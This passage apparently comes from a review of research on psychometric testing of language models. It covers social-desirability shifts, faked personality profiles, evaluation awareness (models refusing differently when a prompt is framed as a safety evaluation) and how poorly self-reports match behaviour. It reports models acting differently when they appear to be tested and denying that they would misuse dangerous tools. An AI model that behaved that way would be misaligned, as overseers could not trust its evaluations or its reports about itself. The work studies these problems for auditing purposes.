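All nine PHQ-9 items and all 14 digital-skill items are scored in the same direction, so these scales could not have exposed a response bias. But if one language model plays every respondent with roughly the same bias, that bias shifts all the answers together and creates no correlation between them. The excess consistency in these studies therefore probably comes mainly from the personas.

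Plisiecki and colleagues gave the same items to the same 50 language models under three instructions. The typical variance of an item across the models was 0.87 when the prompt did not say who was answering. It fell by 61%, to 0.34, when the models were told to answer as a typical human. It rose to 1.04 when they were told to answer as themselves, using the nearest equivalent in their own functioning to each human experience. The role-play results alone would therefore lead a researcher to badly underestimate how much the models differ in what they say about themselves.

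Human benchmarks do not apply to a language model's self-reports either. When a model is standing in for Korean adults, answers more regular than theirs are an error by definition. There is no comparable standard for how varied a model's description of itself should be, so an infit of 0.6 or a high l_z has no fixed meaning for self-reports. An auditor would need to compare the same model's answers under different conditions, for instance by checking whether they become more orderly when the prompt assigns it a character.

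## Experiments that change the instruction, wording or answer format

An early comparison of this kind changed only how many questions a language model received at once. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to eight language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which stronger systems have since replaced. They sent the items in batches of one to 20, starting a new conversation for each batch.

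### Showing more of the questionnaire

GPT-4 described a more admirable character when it saw more items together.

| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

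The other seven language models shifted in the same direction. When prompts contained ten items instead of one, their average change ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 to 0.98 for Llama 3, compared with 1.06 for GPT-4.

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognising the test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once. This happened even when the prompt held a single item, so neighbouring items could not have caused that shift.

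A growing tendency to agree does not explain the result either. Salecha and colleagues wrote one version of the questionnaire with every item forward-keyed and another with every item reversed by a negation. GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points on the first and 0.37 on the second. More agreement would push scores on the two versions in opposite directions, so the average of the two shifts, about 0.57 points, is a rough estimate of the shift towards desirable answers without the effect of agreement. This assumes GPT-4 handled the negations properly.

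The baseline is less convincing because most of GPT-4's one-item scores were close to 3, the score a respondent would get on every trait by always picking the middle option. Part of the shift may therefore be from noncommittal answers to answers that describe a character, rather than from candid answers to flattering ones.

O'Malley (2026) later applied the design to health in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*. O'Malley told GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o1-mini to answer as a random member of the public. Each model completed four questionnaires, on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle, 100 times with the items in separate calls and 100 times with all the items together. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly more socially desirable when the items appeared together. GPT-4o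 mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, but its alcohol score rose from 2.5 to 5.2, indicating more drinking.

O'Malley notes that the design cannot separate recognition of an evaluation from other effects of a longer prompt, such as a more clinical register. Another possible explanation is that a language model that recognises a questionnaire has also learned what ordinary people score on it. The published population averages are about 3 for both anxiety and depression, 3.8 for alcohol use and 73.9 for lifestyle, and all 14 significant shifts in the desirable direction brought the scores closer to these averages. The more desirable answer was usually also the more accurate one for a random member of the public.

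O'Malley's figures also show how much an effect size depends on its unit. GPT-4o mini's shift on the anxiety questionnaire was 2.4 times the standard deviation between people, but 8.6 times the standard deviation of the model's own repeated totals, because those totals hardly varied.

### Asking for a good impression

If researchers tell a language model which impression to give, they do not have to guess whether it has recognised the test. Okada and colleagues did this with nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

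Okada and colleagues had each language model answer as each of 50 personas. They drew the personas' trait levels at random, using the correlations between traits found in people, and turned the levels into adjectives with qualifiers from "a bit" to "extremely". They used two instructions, one to be as honest as possible and one to give answers that would make a really good impression, both taken from a 1997 study of how people fake personality tests.

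In the ordinary format, the personas rated 60 statements on a seven-point scale. Okada and colleagues scored these ratings with a five-trait graded response model, fitted to all the language models and both instructions at once. The graded response model sets the average trait level to zero, so if they had fitted it separately to the honest and the faked answers, both sets would have averaged zero and the shift between them would have vanished.

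For each trait, they then subtracted every persona's honest estimate from its faked one and divided the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

$$d_z=\frac{\text{mean}(\hat\theta_{\text{fake}}-\hat\theta_{\text{honest}})}{SD(\hat\theta_{\text{fake}}-\hat\theta_{\text{honest}})}$$

The sign for neuroticism is reversed, so a positive value always means a more desirable profile. The measure, d_z, depends on both the size of a shift and how uniform it is across personas. It is 2 if scores rise by an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and also if they rise by an average of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

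With ordinary ratings, scores shifted in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of language model and trait, and every shift was significant at the 1% level after correction for multiple tests. With 50 personas, a shift needs a d_z of at least about 0.56 to reach that level. Okada and colleagues advise against using a format whose shift exceeds 0.5. They describe the shifts as comparable to those of people told to fake, although the human figure comes from a meta-analysis of many different questionnaires.

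#### Choosing between two good answers

The second format was forced choice, in which the respondent compares two statements instead of rating each one. This format resists faking only if the two statements are equally desirable, so that neither is the obvious choice for a respondent trying to impress. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, had already compared forced choice with ordinary ratings in six language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. According to Okada and colleagues, Li and Shi's team found forced choice less sensitive to temperature and better at telling the models apart.

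To pair statements of similar desirability, Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each statement's desirability from 1 to 9, 30 times each. On a separate set of 100 adjectives, both models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs, each with statements about two different traits, so that every trait appeared 12 times. Ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most. One pair contains "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily", both rated 8.07. Another contains "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) and "Dislike myself" (1.02). The respondent answers on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate".

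Simple scoring fails with this format. If each of the 30 choices gives one point to the trait it favours, every respondent gets 30 points in total. A persona that is conscientious, sociable, calm, kind and curious therefore gets no more points than one that is none of these. Because a gain on one trait has to be a loss on another, the average correlation among the five scores must be −0.25 if they have equal variances, whatever the respondents are like. Such scores, which psychometricians call ipsative, can rank traits within one respondent but cannot properly compare respondents.

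The usual remedy is a Thurstonian item response model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each statement a utility, which is its discrimination times the respondent's level on its trait, and treats the answer as a comparison of the two utilities:

$$\eta=\frac{a_R\theta_R-a_L\theta_L}{\sqrt2},\qquad P(Y\geq k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\eta-\kappa_{k-1})\right)}$$

The letters *R* and *L* stand for the right and left statements, and the thresholds κ work as they do for ordinary ratings. Suppose a persona has a conscientiousness of 1 and an extraversion of −0.5, and both statements have a discrimination of 1.4. With "Get chores done right away" on the left and "Make friends easily" on the right, η is (−0.7 − 1.4)/√2, or −1.48. If the threshold for favouring the right statement is 0.5, the persona favours it 12% of the time.

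If the persona fakes by raising both traits by 1, the utilities become 2.8 and 0.7. Their difference is unchanged, so the probability stays at 12%. If the persona instead rated "Make friends easily" on its own, with the same threshold, the same faking would raise its probability of calling the statement accurate from 23% to 55%.

#### What forced choice removed

Forced choice reduced the shift for every language model. Only four of the 45 combinations remained significant, and the overall shift fell to 0.5 or below for most of the language models. The other 41 shifts were not necessarily zero, because with 50 personas and the same correction, a shift has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant.

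A format could also reduce faking by making all profiles look alike, so Okada and colleagues correlated the honest estimates with the trait levels they had assigned. Ordinary ratings often recovered the profiles better than forced choice did, but most of the forced-choice correlations were still 0.50 or higher. Okada and colleagues count 0.50 as acceptable and 0.70 as strong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to forced choice because it collected 30 answers per persona instead of 60.

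Part of the loss comes from how the statements are matched. In all 30 pairs, both statements describe the favourable side of their traits or both describe the unfavourable side, counting calmness as the favourable side of neuroticism. Raising all five traits equally in the favourable direction therefore changes η only to the extent that the two statements' discriminations differ. As a result, the format cancels a uniformly good character as well as uniform exaggeration.

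With the correlations used to create the personas, about 45% of the variance among them lies in this common direction, from unfavourable on everything to favourable on everything, so a lot of information could be lost. If all the discriminations were equal, even noise-free answers would recover each trait with a correlation of only about 0.74. Actual discriminations differ, so 0.74 is not a strict ceiling. But an auditor comparing two language models, one of which is better behaved in every respect, could miss much of the difference.

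The experiment shows that a language model can produce a flattering profile when told to, and that matched pairs make this harder. It does not show how far the model produces such a profile without being told. The experiment also used an assigned character as the truth, described in adjectives close to the questionnaire's own wording, so "honest" meant true to that role. Recovering the character from the answers shows that the model followed the description. Okada and colleagues therefore treat the scores as response tendencies under standard prompts, not as evidence of inner dispositions.

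### Hiding what an item measures

The questionnaire item "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is easy to recognise as a measure of agreeableness. A language model that recognises the trait could answer all the agreeableness items alike without having an agreeable disposition. Song and colleagues tested this in eight open-weight models: Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B), Qwen 3 (30B and 235B) and GPT-OSS (20B and 120B).

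They used two personality inventories, the BFI-44 and its ten-item version, and two questionnaires about ten basic values such as benevolence and power, the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21. For comparison, they used 104 real queries that people had sent to chatbots, advice columns or forums, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and had also completed questionnaires. A reply counted as expressing a value or trait if people who scored higher on that value or trait identified more with the reply. One agreeableness item, for example, is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and never mentions kindness or forgiveness.

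Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each language model would produce each of these replies to the query, instead of asking the model to rate them. They then averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each value and trait. The resulting rankings of values and traits differed from the questionnaire rankings, with average rank correlations of only 0.11 to 0.31. The average correlation was 0.74 between the long and short values questionnaires and 0.77 between the two personality inventories.

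#### Structure within one language model

A second analysis asked whether items about the same trait received similar scores. Its measure is eta-squared, the share of the variance in one language model's item scores that lies between traits:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between trait averages}}{\text{total variation between items}}$$

If two agreeableness items score 5 and two neuroticism items score 1, eta-squared is 1. If each trait has one item at 5 and one at 1, eta-squared is 0. Random trait labels also explain some of the variance, on average a share of (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) for *K* traits and *N* items. This share is 0.09 for the personality inventory and 0.23 for the values questionnaire.

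On the questionnaires, the observed averages were 0.49 and 0.53, with values ranging from 0.79 for Gemma 3 4B on the personality inventory to 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. The structure disappeared in the reply probabilities, where eta-squared was no higher than it would be with random labels.

That null result needs checking, because the replies might be poor measures. Among people who had not helped to label the replies, questionnaire profiles still predicted which replies they identified with. Their average ratings of the replies also differed somewhat by value, with an eta-squared of 0.084 compared with 0.023 expected by chance. The replies therefore contain a signal, though a weak one, that the language models' probabilities do not reproduce. The probability of a whole reply also depends on its length and phrasing, which could hide a modest disposition, but the gap between the two methods remained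 significant after adjusting for length. The method also scores prepared replies instead of what a language model would freely write. However, when Song and colleagues added ten replies that the language model had generated itself, the best prepared reply typically ranked fourth in probability among the 15.

#### Recognition and rewording

Song and colleagues then asked the language models directly whether an item measured a given trait or value. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true matches found. A perfect score is 1. The average F1 over seven language models was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09 on the everyday replies. Larger language models recognised questionnaire items better but were no better on the replies.

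Recognition and consistency could occur together without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, Song and colleagues reworded all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make the target less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

| | Personality inventory (BFI-44) | Values questionnaire (PVQ-40) |
|---|---|---|
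| Eta-squared expected by chance | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Original wording | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Reworded | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Language models in which it fell | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recognition (F1), original and reworded | 0.85 and 0.68 | 0.70 and 0.63 |

After rewording, the excess over chance on the personality inventory fell by almost two-thirds, from 0.40 to 0.15. On the values questionnaire it fell by about a third, but the change was not significant (p = 0.078). The reworded values items were also nearly as recognisable as the originals, so they were a weaker test of the idea. On both questionnaires, rewording brought the profiles closer to the reply probabilities.

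The new statements are more specific as well as less transparent. Someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in a conversation, so the reworded items might correlate less strongly with each other in people too. Giving both versions to a human sample would show how much of the fall comes from the added specificity.

#### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a base model, which continues text, to answer requests as an assistant. In four pairs of base and tuned versions, tuning raised eta-squared on the original values questionnaire from 0.42 to 0.61 on average, but did not raise it on the reworded items (0.453 before and 0.447 after). The effect was smaller for the reworded items in all four pairs (p = 0.0625, the probability of four heads in four coin tosses). The personality inventory showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

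Tuning also made the questionnaire answers more prosocial, raising scores in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding reply probabilities rose in seven and fell in five. These changes in probability were similar across pairs but did not match the changes in the questionnaire answers, so what the language models reported was a poor guide to which replies they favoured.

Personas produced a similar split. Song and colleagues told seven of the language models to answer as, for example, a young or right-wing person, and compared the resulting changes in values with differences between those groups in the European Social Survey. On the longer values questionnaire, 62 of 80 changes went in the same direction as the human differences, compared with 40 of 80 in the reply probabilities, the number expected by chance. An auditor who tested a persona with a questionnaire alone would overrate how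 well the language model maintains it in ordinary replies.

### Making a prompt look like an evaluation

Salecha and colleagues relied mainly on language models' answers to infer that the models recognized they were being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. In all six language models tested, the best probe ranked a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time. The activations therefore contain information that helps distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but this result doesn't show whether that information affects the models' answers.

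Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether the way a request is introduced changes a language model's behaviour. They measured refusals of harmful or borderline requests rather than self-reports, but the design would suit a questionnaire. They wrote each of 20 requests in two ways and introduced each version in three ways: as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, and as a standalone request. The surrounding text stayed the same. With seven answers per prompt, this gave 20 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 840 answers per language model. Qwen2.5-32B classified the answers without seeing the introduction.

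OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused 59.3% of requests introduced as an evaluation, 55.0% of those introduced as live use and 47.5% of standalone requests. The 11.8-point difference between evaluation and standalone requests was significant (p = 0.007), but the difference between evaluation and live use was not. The model gave harmful answers to 3.6% of requests introduced as an evaluation and 7.1% of those introduced as live use. Six of the 20 items had more harmful answers in live use and the other 14 showed no difference, but a single item produced 29 of the 48 harmful answers.

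The other instruction-tuned systems tended to do the opposite, refusing less often under evaluation than in live use. The difference was 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.1 points for the 70B version, and Mistral-Small-3.2 and Phi-3.5-mini also refused less often under evaluation. This contrast between developers depends on which judge classifies the answers. When Burnat and Davidson reclassified them with Llama-Guard-3-8B, which classifies answers by whether they contain unsafe content rather than whether they help, OLMo's pattern remained, but most of the differences between OLMo and the other systems were no longer statistically significant.

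#### Letting each item respond differently

Some requests draw refusals under every introduction and others under almost none. A comparison of introductions should not count these differences as noise. For refusals to item *i* under introduction *f* in wording *r*, a multilevel model can separate them out:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y_{ifr}=1)}{P(Y_{ifr}=0)}=\beta_0+\beta_f+\beta_r+u_i+w_{if}$$

The average effects of introduction and wording are β_f and β_r. The random intercept u_i is the item's general tendency to draw refusals, and w_if is how far the introduction's effect on that item differs from the average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) stresses that each question needs its own intercept. An intercept for a whole cluster of related questions does not account for the use of the same question in every condition.

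Burnat and Davidson's main statistical model omits the random intercepts u_i, but its standard errors allow for correlation between answers to the same item. As a check, they also fitted a version with u_i but without w_if. Both versions estimated how much instruction tuning had changed the effect of the evaluation introduction on OLMo's refusals. The 95% interval on the logit scale was 0.00 to 0.96 in the main model and 0.39 to 0.94 in the version with random intercepts.

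The second interval is probably too narrow. Without w_if, the statistical model assumes that the introduction affects every item equally, so it treats repeated answers to the same 20 items as new evidence about that effect. More answers per item cannot show whether the effect would hold for other items. The assumption would be wrong for a personality questionnaire, because an evaluation cue should change answers more on items with an obviously good answer than on neutral ones.

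Whether a system recognises that it is being tested may also depend on the persona it adopts. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a sceptical persona, written to be wary of exploitation, was the most vocal about being tested and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". This evidence is anecdotal because all the questions came in one conversation and each persona answered each question only once. It gives a reason to test each evaluation cue with each persona instead of measuring a single recognition rate for each language model.

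### What a contrast identifies

Randomly varying the conditions while keeping the language model's weights fixed shows how much its answers depend on the conditions, which a single administration cannot show. If an evaluation cue raises reported conscientiousness by 0.8, the questionnaire cannot simply be measuring a fixed property of the system. The difference does not show which answer is closer to the truth, as the health questionnaires illustrate.

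A change in one reported trait should move only that trait's items, while a stronger pull towards desirable answers should move items on all the traits. An auditor can test for this pull by adding desirability ratings to the equation as a predictor of w_if.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* subtracts each language model's English answer to an item from its Chinese answer. It does not treat the result as differential item functioning, which occurs when an item gets different answers across groups or conditions even at the same trait level. The difference alone is not enough to identify the cause, because a lower score in Chinese could mean that the translation changed the item or that the language model described a different character in that language.

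Changing whom a question is about can reveal some of the habitual self-flattery that changing the incentives misses. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked language models how often they would behave in certain ways on a set of evaluations, and asked the same about a generic AI agent. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for the generic agent when the question was abstract, and 0.09 lower when it included information about the test items. On a capability evaluation, where a high score is desirable, they predicted a higher score for themselves, so the shift was towards the more desirable answer in both cases. The models' answers about the generic agent predicted their own behaviour at least as accurately as their answers about themselves, which makes it less likely that they really were better than a generic agent. The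 researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

#### Why a shift does not show intent

Several processes simpler than strategic tuning can produce a shift between conditions. In Okada and colleagues' experiment, the instruction asked for flattery, and the language models were following it. Salecha and Eichstaedt, who worked on the 2024 study, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) in an interview that the bias was implicitly learned. In their view, the models learned it from human writing and training on human feedback then reinforced it, though nobody had trained them to answer personality surveys this way.

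Before any training as an assistant, OLMo's base model refused 10.7 points less often under the evaluation introduction than under the live-use one (p = 0.011). A system that only continues text can therefore respond to the framing, perhaps because different kinds of text tend to follow the two introductions. Instruction tuning reversed the direction of the effect, which shows that training shaped the response but not that the tuned model was trying to pass a test. Llama, Mistral and Phi refused less often when told they were under evaluation, which fits a strategic explanation even less well, since a system trying to look safe would not do this.

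Burnat and Davidson list three possible causes of a difference between introductions: ordinary sensitivity to wording, familiarity with benchmark material, and a response to the evaluation cue. They also point out that the word "safety" in the phrase "internal safety evaluation" might increase refusals on its own. Paraphrases and neutral introductions can weaken the first two explanations, and an introduction that mentions an evaluation of writing style could test the effect of the word "safety".

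An auditor could test more directly for strategic tuning by reversing the questioner's stated preference, such as the remarks about orderly and easygoing people in the first section's example. If the answers follow the preference in both directions, general desirability cannot explain them, but a learned association between the remarks and the answers would produce the same result as a plan to win approval. Burnat and Davidson propose distinguishing such mechanisms by adding noise to a language model's weights, examining its internal states, and comparing versions of the same system trained on different feedback data.

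## Comparisons of self-reports with behaviour

A language model may describe itself the same way under every wording, introduction and answer format and still be wrong. If it exaggerates a trait equally on every item, its answers show the same pattern as those of a model that has more of the trait, so an auditor has to check the description against behaviour.

### Coherent profiles and unpredictable behaviour

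In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first gave a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire to six small base language models and their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered both questionnaires 27 times, with varying system prompts and temperatures. Instruction tuning cut the variability of the answers by 40% on the Big Five and 45% on self-regulation. It also made the relationships between traits more like those in people. For example, reports of high self-regulation went with high conscientiousness and low neuroticism.

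They then tested whether these tidier profiles predicted behaviour. Twelve instruction-tuned language models, including Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the models chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, having been told that some would lose them points. In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, they answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after a user had taken the other side. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

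About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so the self-reports weren't entirely unrelated to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction expected from research on people, which is about what chance would give. Qwen3 235B was the only language model clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

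Personas widened the gap between self-reports and behaviour. When Han and colleagues told the language models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose so much that it was enough to identify which runs had used the persona, whereas sycophancy scores mostly were not.

However, the design made a link between self-reports and behaviour hard to find. Han and colleagues looked for one within each language model, across its prompts, temperatures and runs. If a model describes itself as careful every time and is careful every time, the little variation that remains is chance, so the correlation is zero even though the description is right. Instruction tuning makes this problem worse because it makes self-reports steadier.

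### Asking about the behaviour itself

The questions may also have been too broad. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that even in people the correlation between a Big Five trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. They instead used the theory of planned behaviour from social psychology, in which researchers ask people whether they intend to perform a particular act, view it favourably, think others expect it and feel able to do it. Intentions measured this way correlate with people's behaviour at about 0.47. For example, they ask a model whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it is cautious, as a Big Five questionnaire would.

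They gave 11 language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, four tasks much like the earlier ones. The questions for each task concerned one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. Each policy had 27 combinations of settings, so each model supplied about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per task. They did not instruct the models to act on their answers.

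One design put the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, and the other put them in separate conversations. The table shows the average correlation between self-report and behaviour in each design. The last column shows how well behaviour matched between the two designs under the same settings.

| Task (what the self-report measured) | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
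|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk in the card game (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation over the first three tasks, including a second set of questions for each task, was 0.40, which is within the range found in people. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. Their best average correlations on these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and only one of 88 individual correlations was significant in the expected direction.

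Kocielnik and colleagues offer two explanations for a link between a language model's self-reports and its behaviour. The same tendency, learned in training, might shape both. Or the questionnaire might prime the behaviour, because its questions and answers are still in the model's context when the task begins. Running the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations removes the priming but not the influence of a shared tendency.

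For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour vanished, which points to priming. The self-reports stayed fairly similar across the two designs (a correlation of 0.59), so the change was in the behaviour. Qwen 235B's behaviour almost reversed, with a correlation of −0.96 between designs. An auditor who gave the questionnaire and the sycophancy test in one conversation would have mistaken the questionnaire's influence for self-knowledge.

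Most of the link between self-reported honesty and honest behaviour remained, which is consistent with a common cause. The link for implicit bias also remained, but it was reversed, with language models reporting the strongest intention to avoid bias under the conditions where they showed the most bias. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this expected, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. An auditor could use such a self-report only after learning from behaviour whether a stronger stated intention indicates more bias or less.

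The correlations behind these averages differed widely between systems. When all tasks were combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The 54 pairs also provide less evidence than 54 unrelated respondents would, because much of each correlation can come from the single contrast between the two policies.

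The team also gave each language model 30 different personas in place of varied settings, reasoning that a definite identity might keep self-reports consistent with behaviour. The self-reports became more stable across conversations in three-quarters of the combinations of language model and task. But the link between self-report and behaviour did not recover in any of the nine systems that had lost it, and on honesty it weakened from 0.53 to 0.38.

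### Whether the answer is about the respondent

A self-report can predict behaviour without containing any self-knowledge. Anyone who has read about AI assistants might guess that they give in to pushback more easily on moral questions than on arithmetic. A language model could make the same guess about itself or about other assistants, and it would often be right in both cases.

Suppose half of the variance in a language model's behaviour across situations follows a pattern common to all language models, and the other half is specific to that model. Predictions that captured only the common pattern, but captured it perfectly, would correlate with the model's behaviour at √0.5, or 0.71. Without a control, an auditor would probably report a correlation that high as strong evidence of self-knowledge.

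As a control, *Strangers to Themselves* asks the language model the same question, with the same information, about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself. If the model's answers about itself predict its behaviour no better than its answers about the generic agent, the self-report adds no information specific to that model. Any audit that claims to measure self-knowledge needs this comparison or one like it.

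The study covered nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking a company's policies while using tools. The 12 entries were six small and medium-sized language models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning. Each evaluation had many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition was an academic subject, and the measured rate was how often the language model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when a user objected. The score was the correlation, across conditions, between predicted and measured rates. A respondent therefore scores well if it can predict where it is more likely to misbehave, and scores zero if it gives the same prediction everywhere.

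| Source of the prediction | Information supplied | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The language model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The language model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The language model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
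| The language model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
| The language model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other language models, each about itself | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other language models' measured behaviour | None from the target | 0.53 |

Direct self-reports barely predicted behaviour, partly because of outright denial. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer on any subject. Predictions were more accurate when the models saw the exact items, but with the same items, their answers about AI agents in general predicted behaviour about as well (the difference of 0.03 was well within the margin of error). Each model's answers about itself also fitted the other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27).

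These results would mean little if all language models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing specific to know. To check, the study compared each system's rates with the average of the others:

$$\text{self-specific share}=1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here r_pool is the correlation between a language model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that the measurement noise allows. If r_pool is 0.60 and *c* is 0.90, the share is 1 − 0.44, or 0.56. The share was about 0.04 on a test of academic knowledge, where all the models found the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 on evaluations of how agents follow company policies.

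The two policy evaluations are therefore the fairest test of self-knowledge. On both, a language model's answers about itself did better than the generic answers (0.11 against −0.09 on one, and 0.22 against 0.02 on the other). But other language models' answers about themselves did as well or nearly as well (0.24 and 0.21). Something in the first-person question may have helped on these tasks, but it is unlikely to be knowledge of one's own tendencies, since another model's answers worked equally well. The tasks are also long, and the language models saw only the beginning of each.

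Across all nine evaluations, the answers given with the exact items still had a small correlation with behaviour (0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20) after the analysis removed what the other systems' behaviour could predict. This correlation could reflect self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the items well, so it sets only an upper limit on self-knowledge.

Naming the language model as the subject mainly changed the level of the answers, in the flattering direction described in the previous section. Without the test items, the language models understated their own rates by 0.19 on average. On an evaluation of whether agents misuse dangerous tools under pressure, they understated their rates by 0.42 and almost always denied that they would do it. When asked about agents in general, the same models gave graded answers that carried some information. A safety assessor therefore learns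 very little about a language model from its denial that it would misbehave.

On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier systems' direct self-reports were not clearly more accurate than the smaller systems' (difference 0.02, interval −0.12 to 0.17). Training four language models on records of their own behaviour taught them to predict that behaviour, but also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly matched their behaviour before training.

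Observing behaviour does not always solve the problems with self-reports. The study also tested each language model in new scenarios that an AI system wrote from the same descriptions. Behaviour in these scenarios predicted the rates in the real evaluations poorly (0.14). Outside evidence helps an auditor when it comes from situations similar to the ones that matter.

### A questionnaire written for language models

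Self-reports might not match behaviour because the questionnaires were designed for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this explanation with 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily with users.

Of these items, 240 were ordinary statements with a five-point scale, about half of them reverse-keyed, and 60 were short scenarios with four options. The study derived the traits from the answers by factor analysis, not from a prior theory. Factor analysis finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and gives each item a loading, which measures how closely it follows its group. The study used the first 15 of each language model's 30 runs, weighted so that each model counted as one respondent. It kept 100 items in five factors,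 which did not match the Big Five: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

To see whether the factors would reappear, the study repeated the analysis on the other 15 runs and compared the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\lambda_i'}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2\,\sum_i\lambda_i'^2}}$$

The two loadings of item *i* are λ_i and λ_i′. Researchers usually treat two factors as the same if their coefficient is 0.95 or more. All five factors met this standard, with coefficients of at least 0.957. However, the standard allows loadings to differ considerably. For example, if two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 in one half and 0.6 and 0.8 in the other, the coefficient is still 0.96.

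Both halves also came from the same 25 language models, which answered almost identically each time, so the comparison mostly shows that the models repeat their answers. Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test. At least 90% of the items stayed with their original factor each time, but the verbosity factor changed considerably (coefficient of 0.61) without OpenAI's four systems.

To measure behaviour, the study sent each language model 20 everyday requests five times, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies for the five traits. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated all of them, except those from their own developers. The last three columns show correlations across the 25 systems.

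| Factor | Cronbach's alpha | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .97 | .18 | .53 | .59 |
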